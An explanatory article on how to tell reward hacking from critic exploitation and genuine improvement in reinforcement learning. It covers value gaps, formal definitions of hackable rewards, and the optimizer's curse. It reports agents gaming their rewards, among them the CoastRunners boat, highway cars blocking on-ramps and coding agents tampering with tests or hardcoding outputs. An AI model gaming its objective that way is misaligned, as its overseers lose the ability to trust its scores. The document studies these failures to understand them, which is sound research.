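# Reward hacking versus legitimate optimisation: how to tell whether a policy is exploiting errors in its critic

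## What are a critic, a value estimate and a true return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Many methods also train a critic, a function that predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect, and then change the policy to raise that prediction. A rising prediction often means that the policy has improved. It can also mean that training has found behaviour for which the critic's prediction is wrong, or that the policy earns real reward without doing the job its designers intended.

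Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, give a case with numbers. In simulation, they trained a policy and a critic on randomly altered versions of Unitree's Go2, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands about speed and direction. Then they froze both networks and searched for a better body. Over 50 iterations the search adjusted 358 physical parameters, among them masses, limb geometry and motor limits, so as to raise the critic's prediction. Averaged over three starting bodies, the prediction climbed from 2.4 to 6.2. The reward that the policy actually collected on those bodies went the other way: 27.6 at the start, 25.5 after ten iterations, 14.1 after twenty, 8.7 at the end. (The two quantities are on different scales, so only their directions are comparable.)

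In a second search, Bohlinger and Peters added a penalty for straying far from the robot's standard body. The critic's prediction rose from 2.4 to 5.8, and this time the collected reward rose too, from 27.6 to 41.8. Someone who saw only the critic's predictions would have found little difference between the two searches and, if anything, would have wrongly chosen the first.

Unusually, these searches changed the body and left the policy unchanged. Ordinary training changes the policy instead, but it also pushes a critic's output upwards. In both cases, what else does one need to know before calling a higher prediction an improvement?

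### Reward, return and value

In a toy example, a legged robot has to walk a three-metre track. The *state* is the information the policy receives at each moment, here the robot's position on the track. The *action* is the length of the next stride. A *policy*, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The first policy here is "always stride one metre". The *specified reward* is the reward as programmed, here one point per metre covered. An episode ends when the robot reaches the end of the track or falls. The robot stays upright with one-metre strides, but if it takes a 1.5-metre stride, it covers that distance and then falls.

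The intended task is to walk the track, but the program only counts metres. If the robot falls, it loses only the points it would have earned afterwards. When nobody can write the reward as a program, as with the quality of a chatbot's answer, developers often use a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outputs, which they usually fit to human judgements.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

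$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three one-metre strides give

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 2.71.$$

A 1.5-metre lunge from the start gives a reward of 1.5 and nothing afterwards, so it has a higher immediate reward than the walk but a lower return. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls, and doing so here would lead to the wrong choice. Which policy is better always depends on the reward and the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the walk is worth only $1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39$, and lunging becomes the better policy.

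A *value* is an expected return. It has to be an expectation because floors can be slippery and policies can choose at random, so the same start may lead to different totals. There are two kinds:

- The *state value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ makes every choice. On the track it is 2.71 at the start, 1.9 at one metre and 1 at two metres.
- The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. At the start it is 2.71 for a one-metre stride and 1.5 for a lunge.

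Both are properties of a policy in an environment, whether or not anyone knows them. A critic is a learned function, now nearly always a neural network, that estimates one of them. Its output is the *value estimate*, written here as $Q$ without the superscript.

A *rollout* measures one actual return by running the policy until the episode ends and adding up the discounted rewards. When chance affects the outcome, the average return over many rollouts approximates the true value, and Bohlinger and Peters ran 200 episodes for each of their final designs. The *value gap* is the critic's predicted return minus the return that the same policy actually obtains.

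### How the critic and the actor learn

In an actor-critic method the policy goes by the name of *actor*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a generic version of the training loop:

1. Run the current policy for a number of steps. After each step, store a *transition* (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a *replay buffer*, a large memory that drops its oldest entries when it is full.
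2. Draw a batch of transitions from the buffer. Adjust the critic so that its predictions for the stored states and actions move closer to a target value.
3. Draw a batch of states from the buffer and let the policy choose a fresh action in each. Adjust the policy so that the critic's predictions for its choices go up.

Then the loop returns to step 1. Step 3 uses neither the stored actions nor the stored rewards, so the actor learns about reward only through the critic.

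The target in step 2 needs some explanation. One could wait for each episode to finish and train the critic on the return, but most off-policy methods use a shortcut, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses there. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. For the first stride on the track, this gives $1 + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 2.71$, the same answer as adding up the discounted rewards over the whole episode.

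The equation holds for the true values. In training, the right-hand side is computed with the critic's current prediction for the next step, and the left-hand side is moved towards the result. This is called *bootstrapping*. The critic can learn from a single transition, even an old one, because the current policy supplies $a'$ and the buffer only has to supply the rest. However, most of the target may be prediction. Of the 2.71 above, the robot observed 1 point and the other 1.71 came from the critic.

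The *Bellman error* is the difference between the two sides when the critic's estimates stand in for the true values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write it as

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\right].$$

Suppose a half-trained critic predicts 2.0 for the first stride and, correctly, 1.9 for the second. The target is 2.71, the Bellman error is −0.71, and the next update raises the first prediction. The same subtraction on a single stored transition gives the *temporal-difference error*, which is a sample of the Bellman error and equals it when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues distinguish both from the *value error*, $Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the value gap for one state and action. The Bellman error compares the critic with its own prediction one step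 later, while the value error compares it with what the policy would really earn, which a batch of transitions may not contain enough information to determine.

For the actor's side of the loop, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give a standard formula for policies that choose one definite action in each state:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\right]$$

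$J$ is the policy's expected return and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The first factor is the slope of the action value, which is how much the return would change if the action shifted slightly. The second is how the action shifts when the parameters change. If the value at the start of the track rises with stride length, the update lengthens the stride.

The formula contains the true $Q^\pi$, which is unknown during training. Algorithms use the critic instead, so they update the actor in the direction that increases the critic's estimate, whether or not that also increases the true return.

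This loop has many variants. Some policies choose actions at random, and their updates make an action more likely when the critic rates it above the policy's average. Some critics estimate only $V$, including the one in the Go2 search, which also took the robot's body as an input. Many implementations compute targets from a second, slowly changing copy of the critic, called a *target network*, so that the targets don't change abruptly with every update. The basic loop is in common use. For instance, the legged-robot controllers in *Bridging the Gap* (2026) were trained with soft actor-critic, in which several critics minimise a form of Bellman error and the actor maximises predicted return plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

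### Online and offline learning

Suppose every transition in the buffer so far records a one-metre stride, and the critic is accurate for those strides. A neural network outputs a number for any input, so the critic also gives a value for a 1.5-metre lunge from the start. That value is 4, and no data constrain it. If the critic's predictions increase with stride length between 1 and 1.5 metres, step 3 lengthens the stride until the policy lunges. The predicted value at the start then rises from 2.71 to 4 while the actual return falls from 2.71 to 1.5, which leaves a value gap of 2.5.

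What happens next depends on whether step 1 still takes place. In *online* learning it does, so the robot lunges, collects 1.5 points and falls, and that transition goes into the buffer. Because the episode is over, the target is only the 1.5, with no prediction added. The critic's estimate of 4 comes down, and the actor shortens the stride again. Levine and colleagues treat it as normal in online learning for the policy to try an action with an inflated value and for the outcome to correct that value.

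Online learning corrects a critic's error only if the policy that collects the data visits the states where the critic is wrong. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a graph of six states, two of them endpoints, where the critic overrates the worse endpoint. A policy that follows the highest predicted value goes to the overrated endpoint, which corrects the error. A planner that looks one step ahead always finds the better endpoint when it starts on the left, so it never visits the overrated one and the error remains. The error then misleads the planner when it later starts on the right.

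*Offline* learning omits step 1. An earlier policy, the *behaviour policy* $\pi_\beta$, collected a dataset, and training uses only that dataset. People accept this limitation where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues mention medical treatment, where a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients but records of past treatment exist. Offline learning differs from ordinary *off-policy* learning, which also reuses old data but keeps adding new data.

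To do better than the behaviour policy, the learned policy must act differently somewhere, and there the critic has to estimate the return from acting differently, which Levine and colleagues call a "what if" question. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) is a common measure of how much the policies differ. It is the average of $\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi_\beta(a|s)$ over actions that the new policy chooses, and it is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability.

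If the robot on the track learns from an offline dataset of one-metre strides, the critic's estimate for the lunge stays at 4 permanently. The dataset contains no transition in which the robot lunges and falls, so no target ever corrects the estimate. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that without interaction, there are no new state-action pairs or rewards to correct the error.

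Bootstrapping then spreads the error to transitions that were recorded correctly. In one stored transition, for example, the robot strides from the start to the one-metre mark and earns 1 point. The critic's target for this transition depends on what the *current* policy would do at the one-metre mark. If the policy now lunges there, and the critic outputs 4 for that lunge as well, the target becomes $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. The true return for one stride followed by a lunge is $1 + 0.9 \times 1.5 = 2.35$. The critic therefore learns a value nearly twice the true one, even though the recorded reward is correct and the action is in the dataset.

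Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same problem at full scale on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They trained soft actor-critic on a fixed set of recordings from an expert policy. The return improved at first, then dropped sharply and ended up negative, while the critic's predictions were positive and so large that the plot needed a logarithmic scale. Larger sets of recordings did not fix this, which suggests the problem was not ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises too small a dataset and more data usually helps. One possible reason is that, as in the track example, a thousand more recordings of one-metre strides would still not contain a lunge.

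## How does exploiting a critic differ from exploiting a reward and from doing the task better?

In the HalfCheetah runs the critic was wrong, and nobody had reason to doubt the reward. The opposite also happens: the critic predicts the return accurately, but the reward pays for the wrong behaviour. Telling these two failures from each other, and from a real improvement, takes three numbers for each policy:

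- *Predicted return*, $P$: the critic's output for the policy, averaged over the states where episodes start.
- *Actual return*, $A$: the average return that the policy collects under the specified reward.
- *Intended worth*, $W$: how well the policy does the intended task, as the designers would judge it if they knew everything it did.

The difference between prediction and worth then splits in two:

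$$P - W = (P - A) + (A - W)$$

$P - A$ is the value gap, or critic error. $A - W$ is the specification error, the amount by which the programmed reward overstates the worth of what the policy did. The identity holds for any three numbers, so it proves nothing about a particular policy, but it separates two errors that need different fixes. Improving the critic shrinks $P - A$ without changing $A - W$, and improving the reward function does not correct a critic that misjudges unfamiliar actions.

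The figures in this table are invented.

| Policy | Predicted $P$ | Actual $A$ | Intended $W$ | Critic error | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Real improvement | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic exploitation | 90 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Reward hacking | 90 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Improvement with an inflated estimate | 95 | 70 | 65 | 25 | 5 |

The critic predicts 90 points for both the policy that exploits it and the reward-hacking policy. In rollouts, the policy that exploits the critic collects only 40 points, while the reward-hacking policy collects all 90. Rollouts therefore confirm the critic's prediction for the reward-hacking policy, and that policy's problem shows only in $W$.

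The policy in the bottom row has a value gap of 25, but it beats the baseline by 20 points of actual return and 15 of worth. The critic's prediction rose by 45 points, and the increase in actual return accounts for 20 of them. Rejecting every policy with a positive gap would exclude this one and keep the reward-hacking policy, whose gap is zero.

The errors can also cancel. If a critic predicts 60 for a policy whose reward is 90 and whose worth is 60, the prediction matches the worth only because the critic underestimates the reward by 30 and the reward overstates the worth by 30.

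These subtractions require quantities on a common scale. The table has one because its numbers are made up, but the predictions and collected rewards in the Go2 search had none, and worth on the intended task often has no unit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) puts two rewards on a shared scale by subtracting what a reference policy earns under each reward and dividing by that reward's standard deviation under the same policy. A new policy might then be two standard deviations above the reference policy on one reward and one below it on the other. This scaling doesn't establish whether a standard deviation of one reward is worth as much as a standard deviation of the other.

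Without a common scale, only rankings can be compared, but these are often enough. In the Go2 search without the penalty, the critic and the collected reward ranked the starting and final bodies in opposite orders, which would be true whatever units were used.

### The same behaviour from two causes

Behaviour alone is weak evidence of its cause. The toy robot's lunge is critic exploitation at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.3 lunging is the better policy, so a robot with a flawless critic would also lunge and fall over.

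Jueng (2026) studied a similar pair of cases in *Q-Learning Lab*, a teaching tool whose world is a five-by-five grid, small enough to compute everything. The agent starts in one corner and gets 10 points for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. It loses 10 points for falling into one of two pits, which ends the episode, and 0.1 points for every other move. The agent learns by *Q-learning*, in which it keeps a table of value estimates, one for each cell and move, and shifts each estimate towards the reward plus the best estimate for the next cell, discounted by a factor of 0.95. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but on 30% of steps it moves at random.

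Jueng then changed only the reward for falling into a pit. At +5, the trained agent went to a pit in all ten runs, and it did the same at +20. Both results look like textbook reward hacking.

To find out whether they are, Jueng computed the best possible policy under each edited reward. The method, *value iteration*, applies the Bellman equation to every cell over and over, using the known rules of the grid and the best available move, until the values stop changing. Here the sums are short enough to check by hand. The goal is eight moves from the start, so the best route there returns

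$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) + 0.95^7 \times 10 = 6.38.$$

The nearest pit is four moves away. If falling in pays $R$, going there returns

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.95^3 R = 0.8574R - 0.2853.$$

At $R = 5$, the pit returns about 4.0, less than the goal's 6.38, so the optimal policy still walks to the goal. The agent missed the goal through a failure of exploration. The pits are closer and end the episode, and all its training episodes finished in one, so the goal's value could not spread back to the start. At $R = 20$, the pit returns 16.86, making it the best destination, and the agent correctly optimised a bad reward. The two routes break even at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng reports first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

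The three quantities are not enough to detect that mistake. The agent walked to the pit so often that its estimate for the route was probably about right, so $P$ and $A$ would both be near 4.0 and $W$ would be low, as in reward hacking. Telling the two cases apart requires a fourth number, the best return available under the specified reward.

Nobody can compute that number for a real robot or chatbot, but a weaker comparison is sometimes enough. If anyone can produce a policy that does the task *and* earns more specified reward than the misbehaving policy, then the reward alone does not explain the bad behaviour. The comparison came out the other way for the racing game CoastRunners, one of 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Developers trained an agent on the in-game score, and its boat learned to circle a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each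 time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and scored on average 20% more than human players. According to the developers, completing the course normally cannot reach that score, so CoastRunners is the same kind of case as the +20 pit.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Jueng reserves "reward hacking" for policies that are optimal under a bad reward. A much-used definition from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mentions neither optimal policies nor training. It concerns two reward functions, typically the specified one (the *proxy*) and a true one that captures the intended task. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

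$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower in true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. Rounding off differences between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. If the proxy gives 1 for every room and the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the pair is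 hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, with a true value of 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom fails too. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0.4) but has a lower true value (0.5 against 1.4).

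Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this nearly always happens. A policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

where the *visit count* $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function is then a direction, and the return measures how far the point lies along it. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. Whenever the policy set has room for that step, it contains an offending pair.

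"Room" means that the set contains an open region, where one can change the action probabilities slightly in any direction and still have a policy in the set. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Keeping only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid this restriction, because both sets still have room. But for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable and neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

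Under this definition almost every reward ever written is hackable, including many that have caused no trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also concede that the symmetry of the definition is odd. A proxy and a true reward count as a hackable pair if some elaborate behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true value, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, even though no optimiser is likely to find that behaviour.

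The strictness does have a use. Jueng's +5 pit does not count as hacking because the optimal policy still reaches the goal. But wandering to the goal in 16 moves returns only 3.56, while falling into the pit returns 4.0. The edited reward therefore ranks falling into the pit above doing the task slowly, and this can steer a learner towards the pit if its exploration has not yet found the short route.

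One way to make the definition practical is to apply it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two, the policy that is optimal under the current proxy and a reference policy. The test is then whether the proxy-optimal policy ranks above the reference policy under the proxy but below it under the true reward.

### Worse than the base policy

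Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition on such a comparison. They object that only a rescaled copy of the true reward could meet Skalse and colleagues' standard. They argue that a useful definition should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. If someone trains on the true reward with its sign flipped, the result will be terrible, but nobody would call it hacking. The definition should also specify how bad the result must be, since a mediocre chatbot is different from one that produces nonsense.

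Both requirements refer to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a) - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the averages of the two rewards under the base policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. (From the same definition they derive a bound on the true reward and a penalty to use in training.)

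Their traffic simulation illustrates both conditions. A few autonomous cars share a highway with simulated human drivers, and the true aim is to keep total commute time low. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under typical driving. Policies trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380, whereas training directly on the true reward reached −930. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in their other four environments, which included insulin dosing and a language model. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and unrestrained optimisation left the true reward lower than it had been at the start.

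If the baseline in the invented table is the base policy, the reward-hacking policy counts as hacking, since 20 is less than 50. A policy with figures of 90, 90 and 55 would not count, because it does the task slightly better than the baseline, even though its reward is 35 points too high. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy the policy, but wrong for deciding whether to trust its score.

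In the +5 pit example, suppose the base policy usually reaches the goal. The trained agent does worse, so hacking has *occurred* under the definition. But Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* only if an optimal policy for it does worse than the base policy. Here the optimal policy walks to the goal, so the proxy is not hackable.

What counts as hacking depends on the choice of base policy, and if that policy is poor enough, almost nothing does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares an agent with the *baseline value*, the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. An agent that falls below this value does harm. Jueng could use the optimum to find a cause, but it would not identify harm, because a policy can fall short of the optimum and still help a great deal.

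But a threshold doesn't distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. A robot that knocks over a vase and one that wrecks the city both fall below the baseline value. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference, the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They measure how bad an outcome is by where it lies between the two. This gives $W$ a rough scale, if we can estimate both values.

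### Value inversion

None of these definitions mentions a critic. The nearest formal treatment concerns *world models*, learned simulators that predict how an environment will respond to actions. A policy can train inside one and then fail outside it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball, which isn't possible in the real game.

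Dharna and colleagues call this reward hacking, a term they use broadly enough to cover both bugs in simulators and errors in learned models. The three quantities separate these cases. In StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle. The agents collected real reward without doing the researchers' task, so the error is in $A - W$. In the Doom model, the high score existed only in the model's predictions, so the error is in $P - A$.

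*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this second kind of failure by analogy with Skalse and colleagues. Keep the reward fixed and compare two models of the environment, one learned and one true. They are *exploitable* if some pair of policies comes out in one order under the learned model and in the opposite order under the true one. Both definitions are cases of a *value inversion*: two measures of value, $J_1$ and $J_2$, and two policies with

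$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi).$$

For hacking, the measures differ in their reward function. For exploitation, they differ in how they expect the world to behave.

In the invented table, the critic predicts a return of 90 for the policy that exploits it and 50 for the baseline, but their actual returns are 40 and 50. This is an inversion, because predicted and actual return rank the two policies in opposite orders. Actual return and intended worth are inverted in the same way for the reward-hacking policy and the baseline. The policy with the inflated estimate has no inversion with the baseline, so its error does no harm in that comparison. But the critic also ranks it above the reward-hacking policy, 95 to 90, when its actual return is lower, 70 to 90. This error happens to favour the better policy, since the inflated policy has the higher intended worth,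 65 to 20. Whether an inflated estimate is misleading therefore depends on which policies are being compared.

The central theorem is that inversions are unavoidable on any policy set that includes all small variations of some policy, unless the two measures rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof compares the directions in which the two measures increase fastest at each point in policy space. If these directions differ anywhere, some small change to the policy raises one measure and lowers the other; if they agree everywhere, so do the rankings. The theorem recovers the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues for rewards. The result for world models is new, and it is harder to prove because a policy's value is not linear in the probabilities that make up a model.

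Any exploitable pair of world models can be used to construct a hackable pair of rewards, but the reverse is not always possible. The construction takes two policies that the models rank in opposite orders, keeps one model, and defines a new reward as the difference between the policies' visit counts, $F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}$. Under this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by the squared length of that difference, which is always positive, while the original reward ranks them the other way. The reverse fails, for example, when one reward is given for pressing button 1 and the other for pressing button 2, whatever the state. These rewards disagree about whether always pressing 1 is better than always pressing 2. But changing the world model doesn't change either policy's return under either reward, so no two models can rank the policies in opposite orders.

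A policy that exploits a model has not necessarily hacked its reward. The reward in that construction was invented for the proof, and nobody trained on it. In the Doom case, the specified reward may have been sound.

A designer who restricts training to a finite list of policies can always find an unhackable proxy reward, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition to Skalse and colleagues' theorem. There is no such guarantee for world models, even with a finite list of policies.

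Inversions can also be tiny, so the same work asks when large ones are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step. Then the models cannot disagree about two policies by more than a tolerance $\eta$ in both directions, as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\eta/\delta}.$$

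With $\delta = 0.001$ and a discount factor of 0.9, this rules out disagreements larger than 0.1, or 1% of the maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it rules out only disagreements larger than 10, or 10% of the maximum return of 100. So a model with very small errors can still misrank policies badly when distant rewards carry a lot of weight.

A critic is neither a reward function nor a world model, and the theorem does not directly apply to it. The theorem assumes that both measures are returns in some environment, which a neural network's outputs need not be. For a single fixed policy, though, there is a way to connect them. Rearranging the definition of the Bellman error $\epsilon(s,a)$ gives

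$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \epsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\right],$$

which is the Bellman equation for an environment that pays $r + \epsilon$ in place of $r$. The critic is exactly right about a reward that nobody specified, and a policy that exploits it is in effect collecting Bellman errors as though they were points. This makes it understandable that some authors call the whole family reward hacking. The imaginary reward changes whenever the policy or the critic does, however, and the remedy is different: new data can correct the critic, while no amount of data will make average speed the same thing as a short commute.

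### Does an unforeseen solution count as a hack?

So far we have taken $W$ as given, but in practice people disagree about it, especially when a policy does well in an unexpected way. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that broke convention so plainly that some players thought its operator had made a mistake. Move 37 helped AlphaGo win the game, and Go players now study it. The CoastRunners boat also broke with convention, but people cite it as a warning. DeepMind (2020) attributes the difference to the specification, since an agent's ingenuity produces desirable new solutions when the specification is right and gaming when it is wrong. But it also concedes that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

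The strongest argument for accepting unforeseen solutions is that surprise shows only that the designers had not thought of something. Their expectations about method were guesses, and there would be little point in searching if those guesses limited the search. The physicist Mario Krenn told Dharna and colleagues about a program that designed quantum-optics experiments. Krenn gave it two crystals that produce entangled photons and expected at most $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions of entanglement, but it found a design with ten. If Krenn had treated nine as a rule of the task, the design would have been a violation. The design used a real effect, known since the early 1990s, that Krenn had never come across, and it led to a new line of research. On this view, the only fair test of a solution is whether the result holds up.

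The opposing argument is that surprise is informative. People who write a reward picture a range of behaviour and choose a measure that works within it, which is Laidlaw and colleagues' reason for using a base policy. A surprising solution falls outside that range, where nobody has checked that the reward still matches its purpose. Designers also leave out constraints that a person would respect without being told. In another of the anecdotes, Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to build an electronic oscillator with a frequency of 25 kHz. The winning circuit earned a near-perfect score, but it had no stable oscillation of its own and was working as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. By this argument, an unforeseen solution needs support other than a high score, because the score is what is in doubt.

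Krenn's design and the radio both broke an assumption about resources, and both scored well. Checks that did not use the score told them apart. Physicists worked out why the ten-dimensional design was possible and extended the idea by hand, while an oscilloscope showed that the radio's frequency was jumping about. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, since novelty is a reason to measure $W$ but does not determine the result.

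The harder disagreement is over what $W$ should include. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ends a simulated humanoid's episode when its torso drops too low, and then searched for as many different gaits as possible. One humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The same behaviour, under the same physics, is a success if the purpose is to find varied gaits and a failure if the purpose is to build a robot that walks.

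Some disputes are about whether to judge an agent's actions or its results. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses an *act-based* definition. An agent that reads a file and hardcodes its contents has hacked, even if the submitted program is correct. An *outcome-based* definition would let the correct programs pass, and the study audits each case so that readers can count either way. The stated reason for judging acts is that some of the agents had received a written policy that forbade tampering with tests regardless of the result. A correct program produced by forbidden means has a high $W$ if worth covers only the program, and a low $W$ if it also covers the agent's conduct.

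Where a written rule exists, it is probably the best way to decide whether a solution is a hack. It fixes the standard before anyone has seen the result, so designers cannot call a solution a hack merely because they dislike it, or excuse one because it flatters them. But no rule covers everything, which is how unforeseen solutions arise. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could write down their preferences completely, given enough time, and treat what is missing as uncertainty about what the designers would have written. On that assumption, a later objection is legitimate if it reports a preference the designers already had.

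It also leaves the decision with the designers, who may not bear the consequences. Dharna and colleagues argue that the choice of whose values count is not purely technical and should involve the people affected. In the traffic simulation, a highway operator who cared only about average speed might have called the blocked on-ramp a success, but the drivers waiting on the ramp would have had no reason to agree.

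## Why does optimising against an imperfect critic inflate its estimates?

The value gap, $P - A$, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although people can disagree about $W$. The gap can appear even when the reward is exactly right and the critic underestimates as often as it overestimates, because optimisation selects actions by their estimates, and an action whose estimate is too high is more likely to be kept.

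### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose a state offers several actions, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of two estimates averages 0.56, the highest of ten averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate out of 100 therefore has a predicted value of 2.51 on average, but a true value of 0.

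Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the calculation. The highest of $n$ estimates lies below $x$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $F(x)^n$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that one estimate lies below $x$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, and its average is

$$\int x\, n\,F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the density of one estimate. The average grows slowly with $n$. Going from ten actions to 100 adds less than 1, and even a million actions bring it only to about 4.9.

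The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on the actions being equally good. Let $a^*$ be the action that is truly best. Whatever the errors are, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $a^*$. If each estimate is right on average, then averaging over the errors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a^*)\right] \;=\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right].$$

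The right-hand side is the true value of the best action. Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, derive this from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions such as the maximum. They credit the insight to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), who were trying to explain in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* why Q-learning often failed when a neural network replaced the table of values.

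Thrun and Schwartz also calculated the bias when errors are spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It is largest when all $n$ actions are equally good, at $\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$, which for five actions is two thirds of the largest possible error. If the best action is better than the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, errors cannot change which action ranks first, and the bias disappears. They expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many moves lead to similarly good places, and smaller in games, where a position usually has few good moves.

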